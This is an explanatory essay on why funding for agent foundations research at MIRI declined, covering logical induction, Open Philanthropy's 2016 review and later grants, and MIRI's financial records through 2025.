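# Why funding for agent foundations fell: donors' doubts or researchers' retreat

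## Agent foundations, its donors and the two explanations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what an intelligent agent is and how people could build one that is reliably safe. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and picks actions to reach its goals, such as a person, a chess program, or a future AI system more capable than either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main home of this research from 2013 until June 2024, when it parted with the team that did it. Funding for the work has fallen, at least by some measures. The two obvious explanations are that donors concluded the research was not worth funding, or that the people who ran it lost hope in it and stopped asking for money. One research problem gives a fair idea of what the money paid for, which helps in judging between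 these explanations.

### A probability for a digit of π

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked the readers of a mathematics blog what the 10^100th digit of π is. The digit is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to work it out. Most people who think about it will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten, which seems sensible.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't let a perfect reasoner assign a probability of one in ten to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every other truth of arithmetic implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so the reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the claim's probability must be zero. The theory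 works well for a coin that has landed out of sight, where thinking can't reveal the answer, but it can't describe a reasoner who knows all the relevant facts and hasn't finished thinking about them, a condition researchers call logical uncertainty.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it could leave. Someone might know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to follow. Any real AI system would be in the same position most of the time, such as when it works out the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a program. This matters for safety because anyone who wants to rely on the system's conclusions would like to know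 what good reasoning of this kind consists of.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), developed at MIRI, offered a partial answer. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. Its beliefs count as good if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

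To see why this produces the right answer for π, suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 20 cents per share and pays out a dollar on about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. The total profit grows without limit as the trader sells more shares. So a reasoner who meets the standard cannot keep the price at 20 cents, and unless some fast method exists for predicting the digits, the price must settle near 10. The paper also contains an algorithm that finds such prices. Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment under Yuan's post that the algorithm combines all the fast traders into one and then looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

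No one could run this algorithm on a real problem. It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The hoped-for benefit was indirect. MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016) gives the example of an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the player blunders, the system should not conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid that mistake, the system needs a model of someone who does not see all the consequences of a move, and logical induction is an idealised model of such a person.

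A donor can find a mathematician to check the proofs in work like this, but it is much harder to find someone who can say whether the theorem will make a future AI system safer, and by how much. Donors and researchers therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgment.

### A narrow sense and a broad one

The name "Agent Foundations" began as a label for one document, the technical research agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. MIRI gave the agenda that title only in July 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to a note it later added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the narrow sense, agent foundations is the programme that Soares and Fallenstein laid out, here called MIRI's original agenda.

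Most of that programme concerns how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all. Besides logical uncertainty, this part covers three topics. The first is how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, since the standard theory of learning places the learner outside what it studies. The second is decision theory. An agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself knows that both will make the same move, yet under standard causal reasoning it treats the copy's move as fixed and chooses as if the two were unconnected. The third is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself when it cannot predict what the successor will do. The agenda also covers how to build a system that does not resist correction and how to give it goals worth having.

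The word "foundations" rests on an analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect chess play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that without the idea of it, nobody could have said why a practical chess program ought to work. They wanted to supply the equivalent idea for intelligence in general. They also chose problems that few others were working on, and left out the verification of computer programs, which they considered important, because a large community already studied it. This was a reasonable way to choose research, but it left the programme with few other employers or sources of money, so one organisation and a handful of donors could decide whether it continued.

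People still do a fair amount of agent foundations in the broad sense, which covers any basic theory of agency, whoever does it. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. The programme included logical induction and decision theory, along with causality, learning theory and the study of abstractions, three topics that owe much less to MIRI.

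The explanation for the fall in funding depends on which of the two senses of agent foundations is meant. If it means MIRI's original agenda, the choices of MIRI's leaders explain nearly all of the fall. If it means the theory of agency at large, MIRI was one employer among several, and what donors gave to the others matters as much. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused mainly on the 2017 research directions, a separate set of engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished projects that belong to neither sense. When MIRI's leaders said those projects had failed, they were not judging agent foundations, though the remark is easy to misread that way.

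### MIRI and the people who paid for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then under another name, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about advanced AI as fast as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such AI would be dangerous by default, and MIRI began working on how to make it safe.

Four kinds of donor matter here. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. It gave to MIRI despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, which it set out in a 2016 review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, by combining the judgments of several recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many people, and a small committee chooses the recipients,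 who are often individual researchers. The fourth kind is people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency and gave some of the money away. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

Six dates give the outline on MIRI's side:

- **December 2014:** MIRI publishes its original agenda.
- **July 2016:** MIRI announces a second agenda, on machine learning.
- **2017:** The 2017 research directions become its main focus.
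- **Late 2020:** MIRI's leaders conclude that those directions have largely failed, and begin to scale back research.
- **2023:** MIRI turns towards policy and public communication.
- **June 2024:** MIRI parts with its agent-foundations team.

The retreat from the original agenda, if it was one, started early. From 2016, eight years before the team closed, MIRI put about half of its research time into the machine-learning agenda (*New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*, 2016). MIRI was still announcing progress on the original agenda at the time, so the smaller share of effort need not mean that anyone had lost faith in the work.

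### Three things that could decline

"Funding fell" might mean that the research received fewer dollars, that fewer people were employed to do it, or that no institution hosted it any longer.

Dollars are the obvious measure of funding but the hardest to use, because much of what donors gave MIRI was general support that it could spend as it chose, and its total spending is a poor guide to what it spent on any one team. MIRI (2024) reported in a year-end update that its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, though it was scaling back its alignment research for much of that time. Although its agent-foundations team was gone, it expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, about as much as before, as it built up new teams for communications and policy.

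Paid posts are easier to count, at least roughly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations that work on technical AI safety, with staff numbers that its author estimated from their websites. It puts MIRI's agent-foundations staff at ten and marks the group as closed in 2024. Three small groups remain in the category: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they have eight of the about 620 people in technical AI safety. The Alignment Research Center's four theorists are listed in a different category, though someone using the broad sense of agent foundations might well include them. The count also omits researchers who live on personal grants, so it probably exaggerates the loss when a team breaks up and its members carry on alone.

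The same analysis finds that the number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 percent a year. At that rate the field doubles in a little under four years, and a speciality that keeps the same number of people loses half its share in that time. One could call this a decline, but it could happen without any donor withdrawing or any researcher becoming discouraged.

An institutional home pays researchers, handles the accounts, gives people colleagues and a reason to stay, and lets a donor make one grant instead of ten. A field can lose its home without losing funding or researchers if donors pay the same people individually. If the organisation survives but moves on to other work, the field can also lose its researchers.

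### Funder withdrawal and researcher retreat

Funder withdrawal is the explanation that funding fell because donors judged the work not worth paying for. A careful donor who wants AI to be safe might admire the mathematics and still decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Donors can tell within months whether experiments on existing AI systems are getting anywhere, but they can't tell that quickly with theorems about idealised reasoners.

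The researcher-retreat explanation is that funding fell because the people who did or directed the work lost hope in it and stopped seeking money. This too is respectable, since a nonprofit ought not to keep raising money for research it has lost hope in. The people closest to a research programme are often the first to see that it will not finish in time, and MIRI now holds that alignment research, including its own, has gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

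The two explanations differ first in the order of events they imply. If donors withdrew, their doubts and smaller grants should come before the cuts at MIRI, whereas if researchers retreated, their loss of hope and the cuts should come before any fall in what donors offered. This test is imperfect because grants can run for several years, so money may keep arriving from a donor who has already changed their mind. Researchers also talk to donors, so a researcher who announces a loss of hope in December may have heard bad news from a grantmaker in June.

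Reserves, the money an organisation holds for future spending, can also help distinguish the two explanations. An organisation whose donors leave while its researchers still want to work will run down its savings and appeal for help, whereas one whose researchers have given up will spend less than it could, and its savings will hold up or grow. MIRI reported in December 2024 that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It credited major support in 2020 and 2021, along with its reduced research ambitions. This is strong evidence that MIRI did not close the team because it had run out of money, but much weaker evidence that donors liked agent foundations. Two years of large gifts can hide the departure of many smaller donors, and people who give general support may be backing the organisation or its leaders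 more than any particular line of research. Rising markets had also increased the value of the reserves in 2024.

If funders withdrew, there should be refused applications or grants well below what applicants requested, whereas if researchers retreated, there should be few applications of any kind. The two are hard to distinguish because grantmakers seldom publish their refusals and people who expect a refusal often do not apply. A record with no rejections could therefore mean that researchers did not want the money or that they expected to be refused.

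The most informative test is probably whether researchers can get funding elsewhere, because it separates opinions of the work from MIRI's circumstances. If donors doubted the research itself, they should still hesitate to fund a researcher who leaves MIRI and applies alone. If the only problem was that MIRI's leaders had lost hope, researchers who still believe in the work should be able to find a donor. But a refusal could have another cause, since a donor who would have supported an established team with managers and accountants might hesitate to fund the same people individually.

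### An internal sponsor, or a common cause

Both explanations treat "the researchers" as a single party, but MIRI's leaders had a separate role. They decided which teams MIRI's own money would support, which made them an internal sponsor, and they could lose hope in a project while the people working on it did not. There are signs of such a split. In a comment under *MIRI updates*, a staff member wrote that the leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter was glad that the work existed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski recounts applying for grants soon after losing a job when the team closed.

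If this is what happened, MIRI's reserves should have been healthy when the team closed, its leaders and not the team should have said they had lost hope, and applications to outside donors should have jumped afterwards. Those donors could have responded either way. The case is easy to misclassify because to a donor it looks as if MIRI stopped asking for money, and to the researchers it looks as if a funder turned them down.

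The remaining possibility is that a single outside change, most likely the speed of AI progress, moved both donors and researchers. Soares and Fallenstein wrote for readers who thought that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away, and argued that the theory was worth starting early. Large language models made the time available seem shorter and gave researchers real systems to experiment on. Donors could then have moved money to those experiments, and theorists could have lost hope of finishing in time, without either group responding to the other. If so, both should have changed course at about the same time and talked more about the lack of time than about the quality of the research, and other slow theoretical work should have suffered too. A fall in donors' wealth, such as from the 2022 crash in cryptocurrency prices, would instead have reduced funding for theoretical and experimental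 projects alike, even if nobody had changed their mind about either.

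## What donors wrote about the research

If donors' doubts caused the fall in funding, at least one donor should have expressed them before MIRI began to cut the work. Open Philanthropy did so in a blunt public review of MIRI's research in September 2016, nearly eight years before the agent-foundations team closed. It gave MIRI more money in 2017, and more again in 2020. It published explanations with those grants that were much shorter than the review, and did not withdraw its main criticism in any of them.

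### The 2016 review

Few outsiders can judge MIRI's research, because much of it falls between academic subjects. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI to choose its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and studied five. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, partly to learn what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its advisers.

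The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them examined each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

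Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its original agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it could support. It was less sure of the second conclusion. Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

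The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is unflattering because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. It is also a little unfair, because the results were chosen partly to show the work of new staff and were only a sample of what the money paid for.

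On the research's potential, the advisers agreed most strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) A donor who held this view in 2016 had reason to value the theory less with each advance in deep learning, even if MIRI's theorems kept improving. This reasoning already allowed for the possibility that AI progress caused both the donors' doubts and the researchers' retreat.

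Open Philanthropy considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because it had doubts about the research. MIRI (2016) said the grant, its largest so far, would support both the original agenda and the newer one on machine learning.

Open Philanthropy still made a grant, partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong and that few other funders would step in if it was. It also credited MIRI with bringing new people into the field and with explaining the problem of giving AI the right goals when hardly anyone else did, and it wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It could see a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it felt would most accurately signal its attitude. So from the start,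 the size of the grant was a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy thought of agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy also wrote in the review that it expected to renew the grant after a year, but that it probably wouldn't still be renewing it in two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. If it had acted on these doubts, its support should have ended in about 2018 or 2019.

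### Were the reviewers bound to be unimpressed?

MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that, without far more time for discussion, the reviewers probably would not be impressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the review is weak evidence about progress. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and expects unimpressed reviewers 80 percent of the time if it has and 95 percent of the time if it hasn't. A lukewarm review should lower the donor's estimate of the chance of real progress only to about 46 percent.

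A group whose work was weak would also find this prediction convenient. The prediction can at least be tested, because Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy forecasts for each paper before the reviews came in. He later published the forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | What it attempts | Soares's forecast for an outside review (bad / meh / good) | What outside reviewers thought |
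|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A proof checker that can reason about its own proofs | 25% / 65% / 10% | High praise from the only reviewer |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical links between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither reviewer was excited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Predictions that improve although the answers arrive later and later | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, the other saw little that was new |
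| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | A theory of good approximate answers to hard computations | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

The paper that did well is about software that replaces itself. Before the program installs a new version, it should check a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version should be able to do the same for the one after it. Gödel's theorems rule out the simplest design, because a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The paper works around this with a series of levels. A program that can verify ten generations of successors may approve one that can verify nine. Adding levels requires stronger assumptions about the existence of very large sets.

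Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the outside reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. By contrast, a reviewer of the paper on delayed answers thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results in a day or two.

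Soares had given the proof-checking paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review. The four forecasts, if treated as independent, imply about an even chance that at least one paper would be well received, so Soares did well overall but was wrong about which paper it would be. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported important problems in a proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author posted clarifications.

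The praise counts against the strongest form of MIRI's prediction, because it shows that an outsider could see that MIRI had done something difficult. But the praised paper belonged to an established field, computer-checked proof, with its own conferences and standards. The two papers on logical uncertainty used the tools of existing fields to answer questions that researchers in those fields do not study, and reviewers may have had trouble seeing the point of them.

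Soares more or less agreed with the reviewers that neither of those two papers was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in how badly they fitted together. A good reasoner should respect logic, so that two claims it knows to be incompatible never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. It should also learn from frequencies, such as those of the digits of π. The simplest methods for doing one made the other harder. Logical induction grew out of attempts to do both.

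The outside reviewers could not have known this, because MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Soares had also thought of the two logical-uncertainty papers as one result, and had listed a game theory paper that was not among the five. He gave that paper at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside review. MIRI's complaint is partly fair, since the outside reviewers saw the preliminary work without the result it led to, but MIRI's own request for secrecy was one reason for that.

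None of this does much to answer the finding about potential, which rested not only on the papers but also on the advisers' views of AI and Dewey's long study. One adviser objected that *Inductive Coherence* describes what a reasoner will eventually do, while safety depends on what a particular system does after a limited amount of thinking. This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

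Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions: how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled theory of how it reasons, and how much basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. Better theorems would not have settled either question, so MIRI could have answered the criticism about progress and still failed to persuade the donor.

Other donors may have taken the review as a warning. MIRI's fundraiser that autumn raised about $589,000 from 251 people, short of its $750,000 target. One critic suggested that the review had made former enthusiasts more cautious, but some might equally have held back because they expected Open Philanthropy to cover the costs. Donors made up the shortfall by late December, so any effect of the review on donations was mild. One first-time donor to MIRI partly agreed with the review but gave mainly because the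 other opportunities in AI safety had changed.

### A ten percent chance

In 2017, before Open Philanthropy's next grant, Dewey published a personal view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the core of the original agenda. Dewey thought this research, if it reached maturity, had about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI.

Dewey made the estimate in two steps, starting with roughly 20 percent on the assumption that researchers did relatively little other work on the problem. The figure was low because early advanced AI systems seemed unlikely to resemble anything the theory described. Researchers already had some complete mathematical descriptions of ideal reasoners, such as AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, but Dewey knew of no case where anyone had used them to fix a real AI system or design a better one.

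Dewey then halved the figure because other research might make the theory unnecessary. The most promising alternative, based heavily on Christiano's ideas, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would need to be good enough to avoid obviously terrible actions and to ask when unsure, but it would not need a perfect model of human values.

Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few prominent AI researchers supported its work. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, but Dewey believed it was a real advance in philosophy and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for their lack of interest. The same problems might have explained the lack of support for the rest of the agenda, but Dewey did not have independent evidence that the rest was good.

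Dewey thought the research was worth funding even at a 10 percent chance. Other funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference, and he thought someone should do enough of the research to find out whether the sceptics were wrong. MIRI seemed to him about the right size for that. He was ambivalent about funding its growth because he thought money spent elsewhere would do more to bring machine-learning researchers into the field.

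This is the clearest account anyone at Open Philanthropy gave of how doubt affected funding. Serious doubt was a reason not to expand the work, but it was compatible with paying to keep it going. That level of doubt would therefore not explain a complete withdrawal. Dewey would have had to become still more pessimistic, or something else would have had to change, such as the quality of the alternatives.

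Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case fairly well, but disagreed that an AI system would have to be free of bugs. The worry was about small early choices with lasting effects, like a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. Soares also thought a badly designed system was more likely to fail to work, or to be unsafe in a way its makers could see but not fix, than to cause a sudden catastrophe.

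One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano agreed that it had received less scrutiny, but replied that it was more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that several of its difficulties would also be problems for MIRI's approach.

Another objection concerned the review itself. All four technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. People with that training might well share a blind spot about pure theory. But Christiano had started out on MIRI's side of the argument and probably knew its work as well as anyone outside the organisation. Because of the overlap, the advisers' agreement should count for less than four independent opinions, but it doesn't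 show that they were wrong.

Open Philanthropy had asked in 2016 for a stronger case that was easier to evaluate. Dewey found the reasons for MIRI's confidence hard to pin down even after Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on it for more than 100 hours. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a later essay on "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), was another attempt to identify which arguments could justify making this research the main priority. A donor who found the case hard to state in 2016 would not have found it much easier afterwards.

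### Why the grant grew in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year it had rejected in 2016. Between the two decisions, a critic of MIRI bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would be no more favourable. The critic lost, and the $1,000 went to MIRI.

The main reason for the change was a single, very positive review of the work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field, an interest in AI safety, and the trust of at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

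The result might appeal to a specialist in learning because a logical inductor picks up patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them. For example, if a computer program only ever produces numbers within a certain range, the inductor learns to expect this without waiting for every run to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This single method did what *Inductive Coherence* and its companion had each done in part.

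Yet its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now saw a much more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One good review would not normally have persuaded it to make a grant of that size, but it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive outlook and history in the field.

It had also worried in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made few grants for AI safety. By 2017 it had made several more, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less. This reason for giving more was unrelated to the merits of logical induction or any other research, and similar considerations could also help to reduce a grant.

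MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) drew attention to the favourable review. By then, however, MIRI was moving most of its effort to the 2017 research directions. The grant was general support, so a success of the original agenda helped to pay for a different programme, and Open Philanthropy expected some of the money to go to research engineers. The increase in funding shows that the best result in agent foundations could persuade a doubtful donor, but not that the donor wanted to fund more work in the field.

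Open Philanthropy also aimed, as a rule of thumb, to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy might give more if MIRI could put more money to good use and other donors still provided at least half. If MIRI later planned less research and so needed a smaller budget, Open Philanthropy could give less under this rule without changing its opinion of the research.

### Averaged votes

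From 2019 Open Philanthropy stopped giving detailed reasons for its grants to MIRI. In 2016 it had expected to reassess MIRI more deeply after about two years. On the page for its 2019 grant of about $2.65 million, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it explained the decision in one sentence. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee's combined judgments had set the amount. Open Philanthropy repeated the sentence in 2020, when it gave $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to MIRI.

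Open Philanthropy's staff had found it hard to decide how much to give their biggest grantees in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure they tried instead. The committee's members, who were staff and trusted outside advisers, read material from each organisation and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and could vote to save some of it. Each grant was the average of the members' votes.

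Nothing in the published record shows whether most committee members had come to view MIRI more favourably or a few enthusiasts had pulled up the average. If four members of a committee of five each vote for $1 million and the fifth votes for $11 million, the grant is $3 million, which four of them think is too high. The amount also depends on which other organisations are competing for the same budget.

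Open Philanthropy gave the same thin reasoning, in the same sentence, for grants of $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement. It wrote that it thought it was giving these grantees less scrutiny than it would have liked, and that it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. Anyone who gave to MIRI after 2019 because Open Philanthropy had done so was relying on less study than the 2016 review might suggest.

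Even so, if Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons of the research in much the same way in 2020, then by its own account it made its largest grant while sceptical of the work. Its funding rose for four years despite its earlier doubts, so its support did not end simply because it discovered that agent foundations might be of little use.

The half-budget rule may explain more of the 2020 grant than any change of opinion. MIRI (2020) calculated that the grant, together with money still due from 2019, would cover about 60 percent of its predicted budgets for two years. But $1.46 million of the total came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Without his share, the figure is almost exactly half. On this reading, the grant was so large mainly because MIRI planned to spend so much.

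The published reasons may not be the ones that mattered most to the decision-makers. People other than the grant's investigators or the committee members wrote the 2016, 2019 and 2020 write-ups, and MIRI's staff saw them before publication. That probably encouraged tact, though the 2016 write-up still contained harsh criticism. More importantly, Open Philanthropy chose the size of the first grant partly to send a message, so the amount was never meant to match its opinion of the research.

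### No public reason for stopping

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have publicly explained why it did not renew its general support for MIRI after the 2020 grant. It publishes write-ups for grants it has made, so the lack of one does not show whether it turned MIRI down or MIRI never asked.

The dates fit either explanation. The 2020 grant covered two years, and Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022, just as a renewal would have come up. Its staff teams took over, so the decision may have passed to people with different views. At the same time, according to MIRI, its leaders were reconsidering their strategy and had scaled back their research ambitions, so they would have had less work to seek funding for. Neither organisation appears to have published a record of an application or a refusal.

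## What the grant records and MIRI's accounts show

MIRI had plenty of money when it closed its agent-foundations team in June 2024. It began that year with about $19.7 million, nearly three times what it had spent in 2023, and the team probably cost about $1 million a year. So MIRI did not close the team because donors left and the money ran out. Donations did fall, from $7.6 million in 2020 to about $600,000 in 2024, but it is harder to tell from the accounts whether donors had lost interest in the research.

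### Ten years of accounts

The figures below for 2016 to 2024 come from MIRI's Form 990s, the yearly returns in which most US charities report their income, spending and assets to the tax authorities. The returns are collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2025 figures are MIRI's own. The second column lists Open Philanthropy's general support and the largest other gifts that MIRI announced. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

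| Year | Grants and large gifts awarded | Donations | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy: 0.50 for one year | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy: 3.75 for three years; anonymous donor: 1.01 in ether | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | None | 5.52 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy: 2.65 for two years | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
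| 2020 | Open Philanthropy: 7.70 for two years | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | Anonymous donor: 15.59 in MKR tokens, for use from 2021 to 2025; Vitalik Buterin: 4.38 in ether | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | None | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | None | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | None | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | SFF: 1.6 to match other gifts | 3.4 (December fundraiser, with matching) | – | about 7.1 | about 10 before the fundraiser |

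In December 2024, MIRI (2024) forecast that it would end the year with $16 million in reserves. Its net assets at the end of the year were $15.2 million. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes, which is close to its reserves but not identical. Most of the gap probably arose because MIRI spent $6.5 million that year instead of the $5.6 million it had expected.

Between 2022 and 2024 MIRI spent $13.4 million more than it took in, and its net assets fell by $14.4 million. The remaining $1 million is probably a net loss on investments, since MIRI kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds. So the reserves shrank mainly because MIRI spent them, with investment losses playing only a small part.

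MIRI also came to want a larger reserve. In late 2018 it had enough to cover about a year and a half of spending (MIRI, 2018). A year later it described reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years as "exactly where we want to be" (MIRI, 2019). By 2024 it wanted at least two years. At the end of 2021 it had enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending, so for some time it had far more than it needed by either standard.

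### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI total $14.61 million. Alongside the 2019 grant, it lists another $150,000 to MIRI for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. Together, these grants come within $2,000 of the $14,758,050 that MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy in its *Top Contributors* list, last updated in November 2021. Because the totals match so closely, Open Philanthropy almost certainly made no other sizeable grant to MIRI before that date.

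Ben Delo did not pay any of the 2020 grant. The $1.46 million figure for his share comes from MIRI's first announcement, which MIRI later corrected. Open Philanthropy had planned to distribute Delo's money alongside that of its main funders, and had told a few grantees so. According to an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky 2019), it dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges and never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full $7.7 million. Good Ventures' page for the grant understates it as $6,243,750, which is the total minus the share that Delo was going to pay.

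The correction matters for the half-budget rule, which may explain Open Philanthropy's planned grant. Because Delo paid nothing, its main funders covered about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, more than the rule required.

Award dates are a poor guide to when the money arrived. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI no general support in 2018, for example, but the 2017 grant was still running. MIRI expected $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in each of 2020 and 2021, made up of the new grant and the last part of the 2019 one. If Open Philanthropy paid the 2017 grant in three equal yearly parts, it gave MIRI about $1.3 million in 2018 and $2.8 million in 2019. As shares of what MIRI actually spent, these payments come to:

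- 34 percent in 2018
- 47 percent in 2019
- 57 percent in 2020
- 64 percent in 2021

No further payments appear after that. Whatever the reason, MIRI lost a donor that had been covering more than half of its spending.

### The 2021 cryptocurrency gifts

The loss had little effect on MIRI at first because two people had just given it about $20 million. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry votes in MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that the organization sold them for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

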